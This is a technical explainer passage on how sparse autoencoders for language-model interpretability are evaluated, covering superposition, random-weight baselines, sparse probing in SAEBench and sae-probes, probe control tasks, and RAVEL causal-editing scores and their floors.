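# Sparse probing and causal editing as tests of interpretability features, and how random baselines score on them

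## Features, dictionaries and random baselines

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, in the hope of splitting that activity into parts a person can understand. Each part is a candidate "feature", meaning a property of the text, such as "is written in French", that the model may be representing. Researchers don't yet know whether these candidates are the right ones, and they mostly investigate this with benchmark scores. This report covers two of those scores. Sparse probing measures how well a handful of the candidates detect a concept that people have labelled in advance. Causal editing measures whether changing some candidates while the model runs changes one fact in its output and leaves other facts alone. Well-trained SAEs often do well on both, but so do some SAEs with partly random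 weights. The implications of that result depend a good deal on which weights were random.

### More features than dimensions

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), which pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that many of the experiments use, an activation has 2,304 numbers.

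It would be convenient if each of those numbers stood for one feature. In large language models this seems to be rare, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied one explanation. Suppose that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that an activation $x$ is a sum of the directions $f_j$ of whatever features are present, each scaled by a strength $a_j$:

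$$x = \sum_j a_j f_j$$

A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore hold many more features than it has dimensions, which is called "superposition". Because the directions overlap slightly, one feature's presence looks like a faint presence of others. This interference is rare if most features are absent most of the time.

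The smallest example of superposition in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), in the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means that the first feature is present, and a negative $h$ means that the second is. This reading is correct unless both are present, in which case they cancel and give $h = 0$, the same value as when neither is present. If each feature occurs independently on one token in a hundred, both occur on one token in ten thousand. The decoder has to be nonlinear because it must treat positive and negative values differently. The best linear readout explains half the variance of each feature, however rare the features become.

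Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements on their own. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from such toy models. Superposition in language models is still a hypothesis, though a widely held one, and SAEs are built on it.

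### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to undo the sum. It has many units, called latents, and all of them together form its dictionary. In the plain version that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give as the standard, an encoder computes how strongly each latent fires and a decoder adds up the results:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

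ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent thus has two sets of weights with different jobs. Its encoder weights decide when it fires, and its decoder vector (one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) is what it contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ when it does. Training adjusts both to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the latents' strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps only the $k$ strongest latents on each token, BatchTopK applies the same kind of selection across a whole batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold and sets latents below it to zero. The dictionaries are large. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and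 colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B, or 32 for each dimension of the activation.

A dictionary of three latents in two dimensions is enough to show how the method works. Suppose the decoder vectors are $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$, spaced 120 degrees apart, and that these are the model's three feature directions. The encoder uses the same vectors, with no biases and $\lambda = 0.1$.

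If only the first feature is present, at strength 2, the activation is $(2, 0)$. The encoder computes $2, -1, -1$, the ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, and the reconstruction is exact. The loss is only the sparsity term, 0.2. If the second feature is also present, at strength 1, the activation becomes $(1.5, 0.87)$ and the encoder computes $1.5, 0, -1.5$. Interference has reduced the second latent to zero even though its feature is present. The reconstruction is $(1.5, 0)$, and the loss rises to 0.90.

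Training could repair this in more than one way. An encoder that returned the true strengths, 2 and 1, would reconstruct the activation exactly at a loss of 0.30. But a dictionary with a decoder vector at $(0.87, 0.5)$, in the direction of the mixture, could also reconstruct it exactly using one latent at strength 1.73, for a loss of 0.17. On this activation, the loss is therefore lower with one latent for the mixture than with separate latents for its two features. Over a whole corpus, the outcome depends on how often the two features occur together and how many latents are available. The loss has terms for reconstruction and sparsity but none for finding the model's features, which researchers hope will result from optimizing the other two.

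### Why quality is hard to judge

Two numbers describe how well training met its own objective. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token; Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries with L0 between 80 and 320. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert_2^2}$$

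It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the mean.

A dictionary can score well on both sparsity and reconstruction and still be useless. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited width could reach perfect reconstruction with an L0 of 1. It would hold one latent for every activation, like a lookup table, and would teach us nothing about the model. They call the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction "necessary but not sufficient" as a measure of quality.

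Researchers can't compare the dictionary with the model's true features, because nobody has a list of them or a settled definition of what would belong on it. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third, while conceding that it is slightly circular. Researchers can build artificial data from known directions and check whether an SAE recovers them, but success on this test is evidence about SAEs trained on a language model only to the extent that the artificial data resemble real activations, and nobody knows how closely they do.

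Researchers therefore use proxies to evaluate features. One is the automated interpretability score. A language model describes a latent from passages that make it fire, and a language model then uses the description to predict which new passages will make it fire. The score is the accuracy of those predictions. Sparse probing and causal editing are two other proxies, and SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues' evaluation suite, includes all three. These proxies support claims of different strength. A successful probe shows that a property can be read from the activations, which Shi and colleagues rank near the bottom of their scale. Claims that the network uses the feature rank higher on that scale and require an intervention and a measured change in behaviour.

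*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes how SAE design advances through small comparisons, such as testing a new sparsity penalty or a different activation function, with later work building on whichever variant scored better. If these proxy scores don't track quality, the field can spend years optimizing for the wrong thing.

### The saliency-map precedent

One easy way to examine a score is to give the same test to something that has learned nothing. The best-known example comes from image classification. A saliency map marks the pixels that mattered to a classifier's decision, and the simplest kind is the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. By 2018 researchers had many methods for making these maps and often judged the results by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether destroying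 what the classifier had learned changed the maps.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests. The parameter test takes a trained network, Inception v3 in the largest case, and replaces its weights with random ones block by block, starting from the output, until all the weights are random. The data test trains a network on shuffled labels to over 95% training accuracy, which it can reach only by memorising them. A saliency map that explains what a classifier has learned should look quite different after either change.

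Plain gradients and GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer, both passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed because its maps in the parameter test stayed the same however much of the network was random. The maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that involves no classifier. Adebayo and colleagues traced part of the resemblance to architecture. In a network with one small convolutional filter, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and that pattern is distinctive wherever the image has an edge, even if the filter's weights are random.

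Two complications in this work also matter for dictionaries. First, the result could depend on the metric. For integrated gradients, another popular method, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network were randomized. A rank correlation that ignored signs also stayed high, but one that kept them fell to zero almost immediately. Second, a random network's architecture alone turns images into representations that are good enough for some tasks, so randomizing a network does not remove all the information from its representations.

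The failures did not settle how useful Guided Backpropagation is. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the parameter test depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and compared a network trained to name the shape, one trained to name the digit, and a random one. The correct answer was at least partly known, since the map should highlight the object that determines the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object, produced maps visibly different from those of the random network, and passed the modified test, as did plain gradients. Ordinary photographs, which have one prominent object, may have been too easy a test for the edge-like maps.

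### What a random baseline can ask of a dictionary

If a score stays about as high without training, a high score alone does not show that anything was learned. For an SAE, "training" is ambiguous because both the language model and the dictionary on top of it are trained.

Randomising the dictionary while leaving the language model unchanged tests whether the score depends on the dictionary's training. Korznikov and colleagues did this by holding parts of the SAE at or near their random starting values, and several of the resulting scores were close to those of fully trained SAEs. The activations still come from a trained model and contain all the information it has computed about the text, so a high score may reflect information that was already in the activations.

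An experimenter can also randomise the language model and train an SAE on it in the normal way, which tests whether the score depends on the model having learned anything. Shi and colleagues describe a case where it clearly did, using transformers that process transcripts of chess games, for which the true state of the board is known. The best dictionaries on the trained model scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board, while dictionaries trained on a random transformer of the same architecture scored 0.01. However, classifiers trained on the random model's activations reached 0.89 at telling whether a player could still castle, because castling rights correlate with the move number and the notation.

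Another baseline is the floor, the score a method would get by doing nothing. It needs no random weights, but it is easy to misjudge because it need not be zero. A probe on evenly split classes gets 0.5 by guessing. The causal-editing score averages the rate of intended changes with the rate of other facts left intact, so an edit that changes nothing gets close to 0 on the first, close to 1 on the second, and about 0.5 overall.

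In Korznikov and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, one partly random dictionary had an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing accuracy of 0.500, as one would expect if its latents never fired. Its causal-editing score was 0.485, which is 92% of the 0.527 scored by the fully trained dictionary of the same design. Since the partly random dictionary apparently did nothing, the more sensible reading is that the trained one scored barely above the floor on this model. We can't learn much about either dictionary by comparing two scores that close to the floor.

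These controls don't substitute for one another, because a score can fall sharply when the language model is random but barely change when the dictionary is random. Such a score measures something real about the model, but training the dictionary did little to reveal it.

Showing that a score cannot certify a dictionary also does not show that the dictionary is worthless. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs", and Adebayo and colleagues made a similar disclaimer about saliency methods. When a trained and a random dictionary score the same, the trained one may have learned nothing useful, or the test may be too easy to detect what it learned, and the scores alone cannot distinguish the two cases. To support the stronger claim that the trained dictionary is worthless, a critic would need a task on which some other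 method outscores the random dictionary but the trained one does not.

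## How sparse probing scores a dictionary

The labelled concepts in sparse probing are properties such as the language of a text or the profession of the person it describes.

### From labelled texts to an accuracy

SAEBench's default procedure, as Karvonen and colleagues describe it, has six steps:

1. Collect texts with a yes-or-no label, such as "is in French". Each task uses 4,000 texts for training and 1,000 for testing, all cut to 128 tokens.
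2. Run the language model on each text and pass its activations at one layer through the SAE's encoder. This gives every token one value per latent. Average those values over the tokens, so that text $j$ has a single value $z_{j,i}$ for latent $i$.
3. Rank the latents by how much their average value differs between the two classes of training text.
4. Keep the top $k$ latents and discard the rest.
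5. Fit a logistic regression to the $k$ remaining values.
6. Report the share of test texts that it classifies correctly.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, write out the ranking in step 3 as a formula. Let $\mu_i^{+}$ be the average of $z_{j,i}$ over the training texts that have the concept, and $\mu_i^{-}$ the average over those that don't. The score of latent $i$ is

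$$s_i = \left|\mu_i^{+} - \mu_i^{-}\right|$$

Because of the absolute value, a latent that goes quiet on French texts can qualify as well as one that fires on them. The classifier in step 5 then estimates the probability that a text has the concept as

$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} w_i z_i\Big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

and answers "yes" when $p$ is above one half. With $k = 1$ there is only one weight and one bias to fit, so the classifier is just a threshold on a single latent.

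This invented example uses $k = 1$, with 100 French and 100 non-French training texts. To keep the arithmetic simple, each latent is either inactive on a text or active at a fixed value.

| Latent | Value when it fires | French texts it fires on | Other texts it fires on | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 80 | 10 | 1.60 − 0.20 = 1.40 |
| B | 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 0.475 − 0.025 = 0.45 |
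| C | 6.0 | 100 | 100 | 6.00 − 6.00 = 0 |

Latent A has the largest difference, so the procedure keeps A. A fires on 90 training texts, 80 of them French, and doesn't fire on the other 110, 20 of them French. The logistic regression that matches those proportions has a weight of 1.79 and a bias of −1.50. It classifies a text as French when A's activation exceeds 0.84, which happens whenever A fires. Suppose that among 200 new texts, A fires on 78 of the 100 French ones and 12 of the 100 others. The classifier gets 78 + 88 = 166 right, so the dictionary scores 0.83 on this task.

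Latent B would have scored higher, at around 0.95. It ranked lower because it fires weakly, and the formula compares raw averages without adjusting for each latent's scale. At $k = 2$ the classifier would use both latents and the score would rise. The score at $k = 1$ can therefore depend partly on the ranking method as well as on the dictionary.

### From neurons to latents

Before sparse probing was used on SAEs, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) applied it to language models' own neurons, the units inside their feed-forward layers, in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They wanted to know whether concepts are represented by single neurons or spread across many, so they probed for more than 100 features in seven open Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They mainly used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the classifier's "yes" answers that are right)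 with recall (the share of true cases it finds).

Finding the best $k$ neurons is hard because there are so many possible subsets. For example, there are about $10^{22}$ ways to pick five units out of 65,000. Gurnee and colleagues compared several shortcuts, including the difference in means, along with an exact method that is practical only for small $k$. Karvonen and colleagues chose the difference in means for SAEBench because it had performed about as well as the more complicated methods and takes little compute.

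Some results were good evidence for superposition. In one early layer, three neurons each fired on the phrase "social security" and also on many unrelated phrases, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" from nearly everything else. Other neurons seemed to respond to only one thing, such as French text.

Gurnee and colleagues used the probe to find candidate neurons, then ran those neurons over much larger bodies of text, looked at which output words each one promoted, and in some cases switched the neuron off. One neuron detected the titles of research papers with an F1 above 0.95, but this follow-up showed that paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section titles, which were too rare among the randomly sampled negative examples to lower the score.

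Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used probes to score dictionaries. They collected 61 yes-or-no tasks, fitted a one-latent logistic regression to every latent, and recorded the lowest loss that any latent achieved. This avoids the ranking problem in the example above, because latent B has a loss of 0.20 on those training texts and latent A has a loss of 0.42, so B would be chosen. The method also differs in using each latent's value before the activation function, the step that sets most latents to zero. The score therefore measures how well a single encoder direction separates the classes, whether or not the latent would have fired.

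Gao and colleagues found that this score improved as SAEs were trained on GPT-4's activations, even though the training uses no labels, and that the SAEs scored better than a baseline that probed the activation's individual numbers. They also acknowledged that the score "leans on strong assumptions about what kinds of features are natural", since a dictionary only gets credit for concepts on the list.

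### The two versions in use

SAEBench now includes two versions of the test. The default version uses text from five sources: short biographies labelled by profession, Amazon reviews labelled by product category and by sentiment, European Parliament proceedings in several languages, GitHub code in several programming languages, and news articles sorted by topic. Each class becomes its own task, such as "nurse or not", for a total of 35 tasks.

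The second version, sae-probes, joined the suite after SAEBench was published. It comes from Kantamneni and colleagues, who assembled 113 tasks to test whether probes built on SAE latents beat ordinary probes (on average they didn't). These tasks are more varied than the default ones and include predicting whether a headline ran on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, whether a place is in Manhattan, and whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room".

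| | SAEBench default | sae-probes |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 35, from five sources | 113 |
| Value of a latent on a text | Average over tokens | Value at the last token, in the original study |
| Choice of latents | Difference in means | Difference in means |
| Classifier | Logistic regression | Logistic regression with an L1 penalty, its strength set by cross-validation |
| Reported score | Accuracy | Accuracy, F1 and AUC |
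| Latents kept | 1, 2 and 5 | 16 and 128 in the original study; 1, 2 and 5 in later audits |

The L1 penalty grows with the absolute size of the classifier's weights, which pushes unhelpful weights to zero. Cross-validation sets the penalty's strength by fitting the classifier on one part of the training data and checking it on another. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so it doesn't depend on a classification threshold.

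Published counts of the default version's datasets disagree. Karvonen and colleagues list five datasets and 35 tasks. Chanin gives five datasets in the main text of his audit but refers to "the 8 default datasets" in an appendix. The larger number probably counts subsets. Karvonen and colleagues sometimes drew several groups of classes from one source, and the names in Chanin's appendix, such as "bias_in_bios_class_set1", look like names for such groups. Chanin also compares the 113 tasks of sae-probes with "5" for the default, but the 5 counts datasets. The default has 35 tasks, so sae-probes is about three times as large.

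To show typical scores, Chanin ran both versions on two public SAEs trained on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, from Google's Gemma Scope collection. The scores are accuracies averaged over five runs.

| Dictionary | Version | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 latents | Default | 0.756 | 0.804 | 0.871 |
| 16,000 latents | sae-probes | 0.763 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| 65,000 latents | Default | 0.722 | 0.773 | 0.852 |
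| 65,000 latents | sae-probes | 0.763 | 0.780 | 0.800 |

At $k = 1$, the smaller dictionary scores 0.034 higher on the default version, but the two dictionaries tie on sae-probes. Extra latents also improve scores much more on the default tasks than on the sae-probes tasks. A sparse-probing score therefore means little without the version and the value of $k$.

Karvonen and colleagues report a baseline score of 0.65 for probing individual numbers in the activation at this layer. Every SAE they tested scored higher, but the scores differed little between SAE designs.

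### What the accuracy measures

A high score at small $k$ shows that information about the concept is concentrated in a few latents. This is useful because if one latent tracks French, a researcher can look at that latent instead of tens of thousands.

The probing score is calculated from the encoder's output, without using the decoder. Chanin confirmed this by shuffling the decoder vectors of a trained SAE so that each latent had another latent's vector, which makes the dictionary useless for reconstruction. On a reduced set of tasks at $k = 5$, the shuffled SAE's default score was 0.857, against 0.858 for the intact SAE, and its sae-probes score didn't change. The decoder can affect the score only indirectly, because training adjusts the encoder and decoder together. A dictionary with a random decoder therefore tests something very different from one with a random encoder.

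The score also does not show that the language model uses the information. Gurnee and colleagues write that probing "offers limited insight into causation". A neuron can detect French very well and still have little effect on the model's predictions. When they switched off one French neuron in the 70-million-parameter model, prediction loss on French text rose by 8% on average, but in the 6.9-billion-parameter model it rose by only 0.2%.

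A latent can also score well even if it fires weakly on many kinds of irrelevant text. Chanin points out that the logistic regression sets its own threshold, so this weak firing doesn't lower the score as long as the latent fires more strongly on the concept. A person reading through the latent's activations would find them incoherent.

The choice of negative examples also affects which latents do well. Gurnee and colleagues discuss a probe for politicians. If the negative examples are all names of people who aren't politicians, a latent for political content in general will score highly. If they are random words, a latent for people of any kind will too, because few random words name a person. Labeling either latent "politicians" would be wrong.

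Low scores are ambiguous for a different reason. If a dictionary has separate, precise latents for basketball players, baseball players and so on, but none for athletes in general, it will do badly on "athlete" at $k = 1$ and better as $k$ grows. The same thing happens if the concept is spread across latents that each respond to many unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to divide athletes by sport. Checking which units fire together can distinguish the two cases, but accuracy alone can't.

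Finally, the test examines very little of the dictionary. With 35 tasks and $k = 1$, the default score depends on the values of at most 35 latents. That is about 0.05% of a dictionary of 65,000, and even at $k = 5$ the share is under 0.3%. The other latents matter only in the ranking that selects these few.

### When the probe learns the task itself

An older objection to probing in general is that a probe is trained on labels, so a good result might reflect what the probe learned from them rather than anything the model computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation preserves all the information in the text, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

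Their remedy was to give the same probe a task that the model cannot have learned. The real task was part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that "the" might count as a verb everywhere it appeared. There is no grammar to find in such labels, and the only way to do well is to memorise them word by word. They defined selectivity as

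$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

and measured it for several probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. All figures are percentages or differences between them.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

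The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. On the control task, the large network memorised most of the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised many of them. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered accuracy on the real task and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, did not reliably improve selectivity.

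Selectivity has its own problem, because control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe that prompts a language model reached 74.48% on a random-tag control, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but other experiments in the paper pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that the representation can't help a probe predict random labels. A word's random tag depends only on the word's identity, which is usually easy to read from a language model's activations. Hewitt and Liang had similarly found that linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to extract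 from the first layer.

A more targeted control keeps one suspected shortcut and removes everything else a probe could learn from. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position in the chain. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. This preserved each position's success rate, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels could still use position but nothing else about the states. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, which means they also separated successes from failures at the same position.

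Sparse probing addresses the worry that a probe can memorise its labels by using a very small probe. A logistic regression on one latent has two parameters, and one on five latents has six. Neither can memorise thousands of arbitrary labels, which Gurnee and colleagues give as a main advantage of the method.

The experimenter used the labels to fit those two or six numbers, and also to choose the latents from a pool of tens of thousands. This choice is a form of fitting too, but the count of the classifier's weights leaves it out.

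Choosing the best latent from a large dictionary can inflate the score by luck. Suppose the labels are coin flips, unrelated to any of 65,000 latents. If the latents are independent, the luckiest one would classify about 53.5% of 4,000 training texts correctly, or about 72% of 100 texts. Testing the chosen latent on held-out texts corrects for this, because its accuracy falls back to 50% on new texts.

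A real correlation that training did not produce is harder to rule out, because it also holds on held-out texts. Any latent whose value depends on the activations will carry some of their information about the concept, and a search through a large enough pool will probably find one that carries a lot. That latent's accuracy shows that the activations distinguish French from English, which was already known, and that a search over tens of thousands of directions found one that does too. It doesn't show that training the SAE produced that direction.

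Random labels can't answer this question, because they test for memorisation and there is none here. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That is the conclusion a researcher wants from a probe on raw activations, but it is too weak for a probe on a dictionary. The appropriate control is a random dictionary tested on the real labels, with as many latents as the trained one and the same search for the best $k$.

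## How causal editing scores a dictionary

An intervention directly tests whether the language model uses the information that a sparse probe finds, which probing alone can't show. The experimenter changes only the latent while the model runs and looks at the output. If the output stays the same, either the model wasn't relying on that latent or another part of the model compensated for the change.

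A change in the output is weak evidence on its own, because a large enough disturbance to an activation will change almost any answer. A useful test has to check that the edit produces one particular new answer and leaves unrelated answers unchanged. RAVEL, the causal-editing benchmark in SAEBench, checks both.

### Moving Tokyo into Paris

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark of facts about five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each type has several attributes. For example, each of the 3,552 cities has a country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and timezone. Some prompts ask for an attribute ("Paris is in the continent of"), while others only mention an entity ("Tokyo is a large city"). For each language model, the benchmark keeps mainly the entities and prompts that the model already gets right.

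The edit is called an interchange intervention. With an SAE, it goes as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt about Paris, take the activation $x$ at the last token of "Paris" in one layer, and encode it into latent values $z$.
2. Run the model on a prompt that mentions Tokyo, and encode the activation at "Tokyo" into latent values $z'$.
3. For a selected set of latents, replace the Paris values with the Tokyo values.
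4. Decode the mixture, put the result back into the model in place of $x$, and let the model finish the Paris prompt.

If $m_i$ is 1 for the selected latents and 0 for the rest, steps 3 and 4 compute

$$\tilde z_i = (1-m_i)\,z_i + m_i\,z'_i, \qquad \tilde x = W_{\text{dec}}\,\tilde z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

In this invented example, the aim is to change the country of Paris and nothing else.

| Latent fires on | Paris | Tokyo | Swap? | After the edit |
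|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in France | 3.0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Places in Japan | 0 | 2.8 | Yes | 2.8 |
| Places where people speak French | 1.5 | 0 | No | 1.5 |
| Capital cities | 2.0 | 2.2 | No | 2.0 |

If the latents do what their labels suggest, the model should now complete "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan" and "People in Paris speak" with "French". Copying values from Tokyo also keeps every latent at a strength that the model produces on real text. Huang and colleagues chose this kind of edit because most conceivable interventions would give the model internal values that no input produces.

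Two scores record the outcome. Write $E$ for the entity in the prompt (Paris), $E'$ for the source of the new values (Tokyo), and $A_E$ for the value of attribute $A$ for entity $E$. For an edit aimed at attribute $A$, out of a set $\mathcal{A}$ of attributes,

$$\text{Cause}(A) = P(\text{the answer about } A \text{ is } A_{E'})$$

$$\text{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{B \neq A} P(\text{the answer about } B \text{ is still } B_E)$$

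The disentanglement score is the average of the cause and isolation scores. Both are strict. An answer of "China" adds nothing to the cause score, and a nonsensical answer about the language of Paris lowers the isolation score as much as "Japanese" does.

The isolation score assumes that the model stores the attributes separately, which may be false. Someone who came to believe that Paris was in Japan might reasonably conclude that Parisians speak Japanese. Similarly, if a model computes the language from the country in its later layers, a perfect edit to the country would also change the language, and RAVEL's isolation score would fall. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a feature with perfect scores on both measures may not exist. In their experiments, country and language were hard to separate, as were latitude and longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs,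 so the difficulty probably comes from the model.

### The original comparison

Huang and colleagues tested several ways of finding the part of an activation to edit in Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta. Their SAE had 16,384 latents, four for each dimension of the activation. They trained it on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each type of entity, then used a linear classifier to pick the latents that best predicted the attribute.

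The table gives disentanglement scores averaged over the five entity types. "New entities" means that the test entities did not appear in training, and "new prompts" means that the test entities appeared in training but the sentences did not.

| Method | What it swaps | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | The whole activation | 0.405 | 0.395 |
| PCA | Principal components picked by a linear classifier | 0.395 | 0.391 |
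| SAE | Latents picked by a linear classifier | 0.486 | 0.468 |
| Adversarial probe | Directions that a linear probe needs to predict the attribute | 0.488 | 0.509 |
| Binary mask | Individual neurons, picked by training on the edits | 0.522 | 0.498 |
| Multi-task mask | The same, with training to protect other attributes | 0.537 | 0.539 |
| DAS | Directions learned by training on the edits | 0.565 | 0.573 |
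| Multi-task DAS | The same, with training to protect other attributes | 0.601 | 0.656 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) can learn any set of directions in the activation space, whereas an SAE is limited to the directions in its dictionary.

The scores mostly rise with the amount of supervision. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.48, slightly below 0.5 because the model's own accuracy on these prompts averaged about 95%. The SAE scored almost exactly the same as this no-change edit, and replacing the whole activation scored lower.

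Averages close to 0.5 can hide very different behaviour. When the SAE edited the language of a city, isolation was 0.918 and cause only 0.050, so the edit usually left everything as it was, including the language. When it edited the country, cause was 0.700 but isolation was 0.404, so the edit usually worked and usually damaged something else. The results for verbs contain an even clearer pair:

| Edit | Cause | Isolation | Average |
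|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense, by DAS | 0.920 | 0.119 | 0.520 |
| Definition, by multi-task DAS | 0.065 | 0.976 | 0.521 |

DAS came close to replacing one verb with another, while multi-task DAS hardly changed anything, but the average of the two component scores doesn't distinguish these outcomes. A RAVEL result near 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret without both component scores.

### The trained mask in SAEBench

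SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues, uses a smaller version of RAVEL and changes how latents are selected. It uses two entity types: cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel prize winners (country of birth, field and gender). It keeps the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model is most accurate.

Instead of picking latents with a classifier, SAEBench trains a mask. Every latent gets an adjustable number $\theta_i$, and during training the edit blends the two entities' values:

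$$\tilde z_i = \big(1-\sigma(\theta_i/T)\big)\,z_i + \sigma(\theta_i/T)\,z'_i$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the probing classifier, and $T$ is a temperature that falls from 1 to 0.0001 during training. At the start, a latent with $\theta_i = 0.5$ takes 62% of its value from Tokyo and 38% from Paris. By the end, it takes all of its value from Tokyo, and a latent with a negative $\theta_i$ keeps its Paris value. The change has to be gradual because gradient descent can't adjust a yes-or-no choice directly.

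Training uses 7,000 examples. Half train the mask to produce the new value of the target attribute, and half train it to preserve the other attributes. The scores come from 3,000 separate examples.

One mask has to work for every pair of cities, including Toronto and Cairo, so a mask for "country" can't consist of just the French and Japanese latents in the example above. The original dataset contains 158 countries, so a dictionary with one latent per country would need a large mask. Sparse probing limits the number of latents to $k$, but RAVEL's score doesn't depend on how many latents the mask swaps. A high score is therefore evidence about the whole set of latents in the mask, which may be large, and only weak evidence about any single latent.

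Chanin ran this test on the 65,000-latent Gemma Scope dictionary from the probing comparison. It had a cause score of 0.676 and an isolation score of 0.736, which gives

$$\frac{0.676 + 0.736}{2} = 0.706$$

About two thirds of the intended changes succeeded, but the edits also changed about a quarter of the answers that should have stayed the same. To estimate what is achievable, Karvonen and colleagues combined a trained mask with learned directions, as in DAS, and reached 0.87. The dictionary's score is a little over halfway between 0.5 and 0.87.

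SAEBench uses "isolation" for the rate at which other attributes survive and "disentangle" for the combination of the two scores. An appendix to Chanin's audit swaps these names, but his numbers follow SAEBench, since the value he lists as "disentangle" is the average of the other two.

### Where the floor lies

The figure of 0.5 for an edit that changes nothing depends on a detail of the procedure. An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, so decoding the latents gives $\hat x$ instead of $x$ even if the mask swaps nothing. An experimenter can correct for this by computing the error $x - \hat x$ before the edit and adding it back afterwards. With $d_i$ for the decoder vector of latent $i$, the two options are

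$$\text{error added back:}\quad \tilde x = x + \sum_i m_i\,(z'_i - z_i)\,d_i$$

$$\text{error left out:}\quad \tilde x = \hat x + \sum_i m_i\,(z'_i - z_i)\,d_i$$

When the reconstruction error is added back, an empty mask leaves the model unchanged, so the floor is about 0.5 for every dictionary. Without the error, even an empty mask replaces the activation with an imperfect copy. The floor is then about 0.45 if the model answers 90% of the questions correctly from the copy, and about 0.30 if it answers 60% correctly.

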